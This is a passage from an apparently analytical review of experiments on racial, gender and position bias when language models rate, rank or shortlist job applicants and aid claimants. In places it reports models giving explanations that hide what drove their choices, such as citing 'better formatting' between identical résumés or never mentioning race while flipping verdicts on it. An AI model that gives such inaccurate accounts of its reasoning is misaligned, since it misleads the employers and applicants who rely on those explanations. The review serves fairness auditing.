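However, separate scores can leave many applicants tied, and something else must then decide between them. A strict cut-off can also magnify the effect of a small difference in scores. If scores are normally distributed and an employer shortlists the top tenth, Rozado's "negligible" difference would put about 11% of the women and 9% of the men on the shortlist. Chen and Xiao's experiment showed that presentation can still affect a model's scores when applicants are scored separately.

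### Letting the model decline to choose

An employer could instead ask the model to compare candidates but let it say that neither is better. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models choose this option when it is correct, using their pairs of equally qualified candidates. Random guessing would give the correct answer a third of the time.

| Model | Picks the stronger software engineer | Declines between equal software engineers | Declines between equal nurse practitioners |
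|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% | 99% |

Identifying the stronger candidate and recognizing a tie are separate abilities. Gemma 3 12B nearly always found the stronger candidate but usually picked a winner even when the candidates were equal. Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose between equal candidates, but it also declined in many cases where one was better, and these made up 94% of its errors. A model that always declined would score perfectly on equal pairs, so a test of ties needs unequal pairs too.

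When models did pick a winner between equally qualified candidates, their explanations were sometimes false. In some explanations, the model wrote that the qualifications were the same and then cited "better formatting", although the formatting was alike.

Rewording the instructions affected how often models declined to choose more than it affected validity. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers 95% of the time with the original prompt, 72% after a language model rephrased it, and 85% after a person did. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 37%, 33% and 89%. How readily a model calls a tie seems to depend a good deal on how the employer words that option.

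Even so, the option to refuse is useful, because a person can review a refusal but has no warning when a model confidently picks the wrong candidate. For the median model, 93% of failures to pick the stronger candidate were refusals to choose, and 7% were choices of the weaker one.

Castleman and colleagues also removed the option to decline, so models had to choose between equally qualified candidates. White men then won least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. In their appendix, they report that White software engineers beat Black ones when models could decline, the reverse of the forced-choice result. But the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures for all nine models. This looks like a copying error, so the apparent reversal should not count as evidence.

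### Ratings, decisions and rankings

A better-documented reversal involves charity appeals. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, under names associated with different racial and ethnic groups. When the models rated each appeal alone from 1 to 5, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points higher than White claimants. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places lower, while Black claimants showed no difference. The Hispanic ranking result is compatible with zero, so the reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and both effects are very small.

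Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in the name, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each claimant also had a different story, equal splits between racial groups fell to 2%, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. A test that shows a model side-by-side applications differing only in the name may therefore miss a preference that appears in more realistic comparisons.

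Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). In each domain, they put 40 names on 12 applications. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

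They planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half of Lukk's figure, while the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points in favor of White applicants. The planned test for a reversal in hiring found no significant effect, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

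When the four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them as tied every time. They also did this when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not due to special caution about race. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, even when only the hobby varied. Because ties reveal no preference, the ranking results come from groups in which the applications differed in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

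In those groups, the first-listed candidate gained an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine lists. This was about twice the largest group difference in the rankings, but the data are not enough to establish that the position effect is larger. The paper's title is therefore rather strong for effects this small.

Two paraphrases of the instructions did not detectably change the gap between Black and White applicants' hiring ratings. At first, one paraphrase appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but this was because the sample had put Black names on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the two effects shrank to 0.01 and 0.02 points. These figures measure changes in the gap between groups, not how many individual ratings changed.

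### What the null results can exclude

A result of "no difference" means more if the experiment could have detected a small difference. Vohra and Ravikiran report this sensitivity as the smallest true effect they would detect 80% of the time.

| | Hiring | Lending | Triage | Lukk's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| Ranking (places) | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.232 | 0.067 |
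| Ranking after extra data (places) | 0.074 | – | – | 0.067 |

For ratings, all three limits are below Lukk's effect, so an advantage of that size would probably have shown up. For rankings, all three initial limits are well above it, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in any of the domains.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 600 more groups of applications, in hiring only. With these included, an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, bounded the difference at 0.052 places, just inside the limit of 0.067. They ran no such extension for lending or triage, so a ranking penalty of that size remains possible there. (They also planted known disparities in the triage data, and their method recovered the large ones but could not reliably tell the smallest from zero.)

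Even for hiring, the equivalence test compared only Black with White applicants. Its limit of 0.067 places came from the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The extra data rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring but leave the question open for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect these data after seeing the first result.

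### Why Rozado found larger effects

The two studies seem to disagree about both faults. Rozado found a clear lean towards women and a strong position effect, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant lean and a weak position effect. We can compare the position effects by converting places into win rates. A candidate's rank is one plus the number of rivals ahead, so Vohra and Ravikiran's gain of 0.11 places, spread over three rivals, means beating each of them roughly 53% or 54% of the time, compared with 63.5% in Rozado's study.

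This could be because Rozado compared similar résumés, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's ranked groups mixed four levels of quality. By the formula above, a bias that gets a candidate chosen in 63.5% of close comparisons would do so in only about 53% or 54% if the gaps between candidates were around four times as wide. The women's share would likewise fall from 56.9% to under 52%, a preference worth less than a tenth of a place in a list of four. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring rankings probably would not have revealed a preference that small, so their null result doesn't refute Rozado's finding.

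Rozado's models also had to name a winner, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in every version. They left out a forced version because, they argue, a forced order among identical applications is arbitrary apart from the effect of position. Rozado's results suggest that this isn't quite right for all models. His résumés were similar but not identical, and when forced to choose between them, the models tended to favour women and were also influenced by position.

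The models also differ by more than a year of development. Rozado tested models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind those that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. Newer models may be steadier, as Castleman and colleagues' results for ties suggest. But neither Rozado nor Vohra and Ravikiran separately varied the models, the spread of candidate quality and the permission to declare a tie, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

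### When the order overrides a real preference

If two candidates are equally good and the model must choose one, picking the first does no more harm than tossing a coin, as long as the order is random. Order does more harm if it makes a weaker candidate win. Researchers disagree about which of these happens.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) supports the harmless reading. It interprets a model that always picks "A", whichever option has that label, as indifferent between the options, because a forced choice leaves no other way to express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and a statistical model of preferences built on these averages predicted further choices better than one built without averaging. Order effects also became rarer as language models grew larger.

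*Fragile preferences* argues that some order effects hide a real preference. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a model values candidate a at 5 and candidate b at 5.1, and whoever is listed first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero the first candidate always wins, so the model looks indifferent. When random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added, a wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, but b wins 87.5% of the time when listed first, which reveals the preference for b.

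The researchers then looked for this pattern in three older models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, by repeating comparisons in both orders at temperature 1. In one résumé comparison, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other, although the order had decided the result at temperature 0. An employer who asked once at temperature 0 would have rejected the candidate the model usually preferred whenever the other was listed first.

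Both readings can be true of different pairs. An order effect can reverse only preferences weaker than the effect itself. An effect of $0.35\sigma$ could reverse the preference in about 27% of pairs, and some of those preferences will be too slight to matter.

An employer comparing two candidates can therefore ask in both orders and accept the result if the same person wins twice. If the verdicts differ, the pair is close, and a person can decide or the employer can sample further. Repeating the request helps only if the order alternates, since repeating one order reproduces the position effect. It can also take many requests, as *The Coin Flip Judge* found that a majority of 11 trials was needed, on average, to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability.

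Randomising the order once for each pair takes fewer queries and achieves less. It stops the order from systematically favouring any candidate, but individual verdicts still depend on which order was drawn. Neither method removes a preference for a group. Rozado found that models chose women 56.9% of the time, even though each gender was listed first equally often.

The direction of the order effect can change, so a fixed correction against the first candidate wouldn't remove it. In *Fragile preferences*, the models tended to favour the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. With three résumés in the prompt, GPT-4o mini favoured the middle one at three of the four quality levels.

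The order effect may also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose between two people for outcomes such as a promotion or a mortgage, and they chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. When the outcome was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, the order effect was much weaker or absent. Similarly, the models chose women for 56.4% of the good outcomes and 48.7% of the bad ones.

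That is hard to explain by a habit of naming the first person alone, because the habit should affect layoffs too. If being first only made a person look better, models should pick the second person for layoffs more often. A combination of both effects would fit, since they would add up for promotions and cancel out for layoffs, but Rozado's data can't confirm this.

### Longer lists

Adding candidates makes order harder to control. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sets of three candidates in all six orders, and the order markedly changed a candidate's chances. GPT-4 often gave a candidate a probability near zero or one, although the researchers had designed the prompts to produce an even choice.

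The number of possible orders grows from six for three candidates to more than 3.6 million for ten, so averaging over all of them is impractical. An alternative is to rotate the list so that each candidate occupies each position once. For 20 candidates, this takes 20 requests of 20 résumés each, so the model processes 400 résumés, compared with 20 if it scored each candidate once.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, studied much longer lists, though not in hiring. Each task had one correct answer among 5 to 160 options. As the list grew, accuracy fell, and the models increasingly chose early options and had more trouble finding a correct answer near the end. Prompt length explained only part of the decline, since accuracy didn't fall in the same steady way when Lin and colleagues added irrelevant text instead of more options.

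Two remedies each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both a question-answering task and a medical task when there were 160 options. One pooled the model's answers over several shuffled orders. The other split the options into small groups and compared the winners in later rounds. If an employer uses the second method to draw up a shortlist, the number of people who advance from each group matters. If only one does, a strong applicant can lose to an even stronger one while a weaker applicant advances from another group.

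Researchers can also change how the model reads the list. Language models track the position of each piece of text, and many give less weight to distant text, so the last résumés in a long prompt are at a disadvantage because they are furthest from the job description. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, number the positions in every résumé as though it came directly after the job description. They also let the résumés interact mainly through a few special markers, and give candidates random labels during training so that the model doesn't learn to favour particular labels.

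Their system recommended candidates better than existing methods on two real datasets. However, it only works with a model whose internals the employer can modify, which excludes most commercial ones. It also learns from earlier matches between people and jobs, so it may reproduce the preferences that shaped them.

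## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

In a plain name-swap test, researchers give the model one application at a time and change only the name, so neither a rival candidate nor the order of candidates can affect the verdict. Social scientists ran such tests on human employers long before language models existed, and researchers usually compare the models' results with those field experiments.

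### Field experiments on employers

The best-known field experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick names that were much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They left out names that people didn't associate with the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome.

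Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-associated names and 6.45% of those with Black-associated names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. So a name may also affect how much an applicant's qualifications count, and a test that uses résumés of only one quality would not detect this.

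Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted results by advert. Employers favoured the White applicants in 8.4% of cases and the Black applicants in 3.5%, and treated both alike in the rest, mostly by calling nobody. The résumés sent to each employer also differed in content, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. The 3.5% therefore doesn't show that some employers preferred Black names. Randomly assigning names gives a sound estimate of the group gap among employers, but not the flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when only the name does. A language model has no memory of the first request, so a tester can send it applications that differ only in name and measure both.

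In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap varied widely across companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

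Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, which is larger than the average race gap.

Kline and colleagues also compared different names within the same race and gender and found no detectable difference in contact rates. This suggests that employers were reacting to the group a name signals, not to the particular name.

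### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 entry-level job adverts, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name. The model saw the advert's employer, job title, location and date, but no job description, and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. They tested for gender differences in the same way, using 48,048 pairs.

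GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92 points. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but these gaps were not significant after correction for the number of tests. The other four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 later models with gender results, ten favoured women and two showed no gap.

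Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 percentage points, citing Kline and colleagues. The main estimate in Kline and colleagues' experiment is 2.1 points, which is about equal to GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. Percentage points are also an awkward way to compare the two, because GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to 91% of applications and the employers contacted only 24%. White names raised the odds of a yes from GPT-3.5-turbo by about 30% and the odds of contact from an employer by about 12%, so the model's preference for White names looks stronger when measured by odds.

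The published counts of discordant pairs also give each model's flip rate. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the White name in 1,460 pairs and the Black name in 2,183. These 3,643 discordant pairs give a flip rate of 15.2%, while the gap between the White and Black names was 3.01 points. Gemma-4-31B had 547 discordant pairs, a flip rate of 2.3%.

| Model | Flip rate, race | Favoured by (points) | Flip rate, gender | Favoured by (points) |
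|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | Black, 3.01 | 13.7% | Women, 0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 11.7% | Black, 0.16* | 7.7% | Women, 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.5% | Black, 0.35* | 10.5% | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9.2% | Black, 1.04 | 10.4% | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | Black, 0.37 | 7.8% | Women, 0.03* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.4% | Black, 0.14* | 7.1% | Men, 0.11* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.9% | Black, 0.40 | – | – |
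| GLM-5.1 | 5.9% | Black, 1.60 | 5.7% | Women, 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | White, 2.12 | 5.4% | Men, 1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.6% | Black, 1.04 | 5.6% | Women, 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1% | Black, 0.70 | 3.8% | Women, 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | Black, 0.61 | 4.3% | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.7% | Black, 0.16* | 4.0% | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.3% | Black, 0.67 | 2.3% | Women, 0.18 |

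\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Gao and colleagues describe OpenAI's models as moving from favouring White names, through favouring Black names, to neutrality with GPT-5.4 mini. The gap did follow that pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini reversed its verdict in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo (5.8%) or GPT-4o mini (3.8%). Gemma-4-31B's gap is small because the name rarely changed its verdict. It had the fewest reversals of any model, but 65% of them favoured the Black name, compared with 60% for Llama-3.1-8B.

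(GPT-oss-120b is a less reliable example. It said yes to 13% of applications in the race experiment and 45% in the gender experiment, although Gao and colleagues built both sets of profiles in much the same way. They don't explain the difference, and perhaps something about the setup changed between the two runs.)

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and call the resulting decisions deterministic, so they ran no retest baseline. Without one, we can't tell how many of these flips the names caused. Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences in how a server processes a request can change which word is most likely, and this may change a borderline verdict. If GPT-5.4 mini's retest baseline were 7%, names would have almost no effect on its verdicts, whereas if it were zero, names would decide the outcome for about one applicant in 14, with effects in both directions.

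To find out whether race matters, researchers would also have to swap one White-associated name for another, much as Kline and colleagues compared names within each group. The gaps between groups are more reliable here than the flip rates, because random flips tend to cancel out.

### Names and the summaries of résumés

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can be far from deterministic at temperature zero. The experiment covered the step before a hiring decision, in which one model summarises a résumé for a recruiter or another model to judge. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from standard descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real adverts. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for a man and one for a woman in each of four racial or ethnic groups. Four models, all from 2024, ran every request twice at temperature zero, producing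 982,656 summaries.

Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The models nearly always followed the instruction to leave out names and gendered pronouns. The facts and overall tone hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sentence was less stable. In one pair, Llama-3.1-8B listed "the ability to direct staff" among the strengths of an applicant for chief executive with an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" when the name was a Black man's.

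Nghiem and colleagues used a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each sentence portrays someone as taking charge. It gave these two sentences 0.08 and 0.90. I'm not sure a recruiter would see such a large difference between them.

They then tested whether such changes matter for later decisions. Two models, GPT-4o mini and a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, rated each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10 on the basis of the résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the whole summary. Suppose an applicant needs at least 6 to pass, and $k$ of the eight versions do so. Eight versions make 28 pairs, and the share of pairs with different verdicts is

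$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

Averaged over 5,000 sets of eight, the flip rates were:

| What the judging model saw | GPT-4o mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models judged résumés directly, some groups scored significantly higher than others. When they judged only the fourth sentence of the summary, the differences between groups became negligible, but the flip rate rose. Someone auditing only the gaps between groups would therefore have chosen the less stable procedure. The models flipped much less often with the whole summary than with the fourth sentence alone. Compared with the résumé, the whole summary made GPT-4o mini flip slightly less often and Gemma slightly more often. Employers who use complete summaries probably have less reason to worry about flips than the single-sentence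 results suggest.

Most of the instability also appeared when the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues identified the cases where swapping the name caused an unusually large change in the fourth sentence. In 72% to 88% of them, rerunning the request under the same name also caused an unusually large change. If the two changes were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%. Changing the name altered the wording of GPT-4o mini's summary barely more than a rerun did, but it had a clearer effect on the three open-weight models.

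An employer can use this overlap without knowing anyone's race or gender. Running each request twice would flag about three quarters of the cases in which a different name could greatly change the summary. It would also flag around a fifth of all cases, so it only helps an employer who has people to review them.

The extra changes that names caused may or may not reflect race. Large shifts were less common between two names from the same racial group than between names from different groups, and the length of the names made no difference. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the demographic contrast is responsible. But they gave both names in a racial group the same surname, so names from the same group differed only in first name, while names from different groups differed in surname too. Changing more text could therefore explain some of the additional instability.

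### Company details and strict selection

Gao and colleagues used much barer prompts than an employer would. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts with more realistic detail. They used between 111 and 120 real résumés from information technology, and signalled race and gender with a name, a matching email address and pronouns. In the plain version, the model read the résumé and answered yes or no to offering an interview. The realistic version also named the company and the job's location and included a long description of the company's culture, copied from its careers website.

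Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One of them expressly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. These are the results with the description of Meta, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | Interview rate, plain prompt | Lead of Black candidates (points) | Interview rate, Meta prompt | Lead of Black candidates (points) |
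|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 2.0 | 40% | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 |

All seven models looked close to fair with the plain prompt. With the Meta prompt, they all favoured Black candidates, by up to 12 points, and women, by between 0.4 and 7 points.

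The longer prompt also made the models stricter, which could have caused the gaps. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are borderline, so a preference for one group changes few decisions. If the models' scores are normally distributed and a Black-associated name adds a fixed amount, Black candidates' lead of 2.0 points with Mistral at an interview rate of 87% would grow to about 3.5 points at a rate of 40%. The actual lead was 11.6 points, so stricter selection accounts for only a small part of it. Gemma-3 12B slightly favoured White candidates with the plain prompt, and changing the cut-off could not have reversed that.

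No instruction against bias worked reliably. Mistral's lead was 4.1 points under the instruction that ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups and 13 to 15 points under the other three. Gemini's lead under that same instruction was 10.8 points, and GPT-4o did best with the short legal reminder. Some of this variation will be due to chance, because each figure comes from so few résumés. Every prompt contained one of the instructions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they reduced the lean, had no effect or contributed to it.

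Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, so they removed it for the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same. The models also favoured Black and female candidates when given descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. Karvonen and Marks didn't try a neutral text of the same length, which would have shown whether the content of the description matters at all.

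They also asked three commercial models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet replacing Claude Sonnet 4, to give brief reasons before answering. With the Meta prompt, Black candidates' lead then fell to 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost nothing for Gemini and 3.9 points for GPT-4o. When the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the leads were 7.8, 7.4 and 4.6 points, respectively.

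For GPT-4o, the lead in points hardly changed, but its interview rate fell from about 80% to 20%, so the same few points meant far more. Black candidates had received 5% more interviews than White candidates, and now they received 26% more. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted 62% of candidates. A model that sees one résumé at a time has no pool from which to pick the top tenth.)

In one version of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on 63 résumés, more than half of the set, depending on the identity attached, but its stated reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In the example that Karvonen and Marks give, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because her technical skills were transferable, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. Someone who read only these explanations would have found both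 verdicts reasonable. Some of the 63 reversals may have been due to chance, because the experiment had no retest baseline.

### College affiliations instead of names

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent this kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether that is enough by removing the names and adding a line about membership in a college's alumni network. For Black candidates, the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and for White candidates it was Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. The colleges were paired by city, Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta.

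With the Meta prompt, all four open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges under all four instructions. The average lead was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, 2.6 points for Gemma-3 27B and 2.3 points for Gemma-2 27B. For Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, this was about two thirds to three quarters of the lead that names had produced.

A college is a less clean signal of race than a name, because a recruiter may consider the college itself relevant. Bertrand and Mullainathan decided against using affiliations because they felt these might convey more than race. Karvonen and Marks matched the colleges only roughly for academic standing, and they acknowledge that prestige or academic focus could have affected the results. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the gap shrank when they edited the models' internal representation of race, which they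 had derived from a different set of texts.

### What developers publish

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. A second language model compared the answers so researchers didn't have to read private conversations. The study is relevant to someone who asks a chatbot for career advice, but it doesn't show how the model would judge that person's application.

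Developers tend to summarise such results very briefly for newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of "bias and integrity", among other areas. An employer can't derive a flip rate or a group gap from that statement. Independent tests are more informative but take time. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no significant gaps, also did not test the models released towards the end of the year.

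### Why the direction differs

Human employers favoured White names, as did GPT-3.5-turbo. Most later models favoured Black names or showed no preference, and when Rozado made models choose between a man and a woman, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several tests with other results. In one, models' advice disadvantaged Black women the most. In another, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names typical of White women.

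Gao and colleagues attribute the change to model generation. They say that models first learn the preferences in human writing, and that the later training developers use to shape a model's behaviour has since pushed the other way. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The claim of a reversal rests on a single model from 2023, and they did not compare any model before and after that later training. Two Llama models released four months apart also differed by almost 3 points, which generation can't explain.

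Gao and colleagues also point out that models that lean more strongly towards Black names tend to lean towards women, which would fit a common cause in training. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but close to zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

Results from older models weaken the account further. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2023, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. So favouring women was already common in the generation that GPT-3.5-turbo is supposed to represent.

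The evidence for an effect of context is stronger, because Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt and kept the models and résumés the same. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash also allow a rough comparison between the two experiments. It favoured Black candidates by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' test and by 0.5 points with Karvonen and Marks's plain prompt, but by 8.4 points when their prompt described Meta. Gao and colleagues' prompts also named the employer and the location, so those details alone are probably not enough to produce a large gap. Context may explain why gaps are large in some experiments and negligible in others, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo's gap ran in the opposite direction from those of other models given the same prompts.

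The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked. Gerszberg and colleagues asked separately whether the model would hire the applicant and what salary it would offer. Five of the seven models offered women less than men on average, although women were more likely to be hired. The pay gap was small, under three cents on the dollar across all industries. But an employer who tested only the hiring decision would have concluded that these models favoured women and would have missed the pay gap.

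## Experiments that signal identity by other means, in hiring and in lending

Besides the name, an application can reveal a person's group through pronouns, languages, hobbies, writing style and home address, and most of these cues remain when an employer removes the names. Experiments that compare cues have found that the effects of different cues for the same group vary more than we would expect if a model reacted to the group itself.

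### Several cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran the largest comparison, with 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked for advice on whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether the treatment they had experienced was illegal. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race in four ways:

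- a first name, such as Tyrone, in a short note above the question
- dialect, by rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from that group
- an outright statement, such as "User is a Black male"

To compare cues, they first measured how much each one changed the answer to each question. For question $i$, with cue $c$ for group $g$, the change is

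$$d_{c,g}(i) = \bar{y}_{c,g}(i) - \bar{y}_{0}(i)$$

where $\bar{y}_{c,g}(i)$ is the average answer with the cue and $\bar{y}_{0}(i)$ the average answer without any cue. Repeating this for thousands of questions gives a long list of changes for each cue and group. Tonneau and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between pairs of lists, which is 1 if the changes rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They did this for each model and averaged the results using Fisher's transformation, a standard way to average correlations.

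The way a prompt signalled race affected how the answers changed more than the race it signalled did. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 when the cue was the same and the group differed, but about 0.66 when the group was the same and the cue differed. For example, a note with a Black-associated name changed the answers in almost the same way as a note with a White-associated name, but in a rather different way from an earlier conversation with a Black user. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with an average correlation of 0.49.

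Noise can inflate these correlations, because every change is measured from the same no-cue answer and any randomness in that answer enters both lists. The no-cue average seems to rest on one to three replies per question, while the average for a list of Black-associated names covers 100 names. If names had no effect, nearly all of the measured change would be noise in the no-cue answer, and any two lists of names would correlate almost perfectly. Dialect has only one version of each question, so it is about as noisy as the no-cue answer. Its correlation with names would be around $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, even if neither had any effect. The actual figure of 0.66 is lower, so dialect probably does change the answers in its own way, but neither 0.66 nor 0.98 measures only how the models react to a group.

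A correlation doesn't detect a difference that is the same for every question. If a model told every Black user to ask for $5,000 less than a White user, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for Black and White users under each cue. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no gap, while dialect and outright statements often produced one. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight.

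An auditor relying on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but three of the seven sets of cues were lists of names, so names strongly influenced the majority.

One reason a name test cannot stand for all cues is that names can be weak signals. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users whose race the prompt stated, but only 9% to 36% of those with Black-associated first names, depending on the list. A model that doesn't connect a name with a race may pass a name-swap test and still treat people differently when their race is clear. GPT-5.2's salary advice was $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black, whereas the race that the researchers had signalled made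 no significant difference. (This is an association, since nobody can randomise the model's guess. Hiring experiments often add a surname or pronouns, which may make the signal stronger.)

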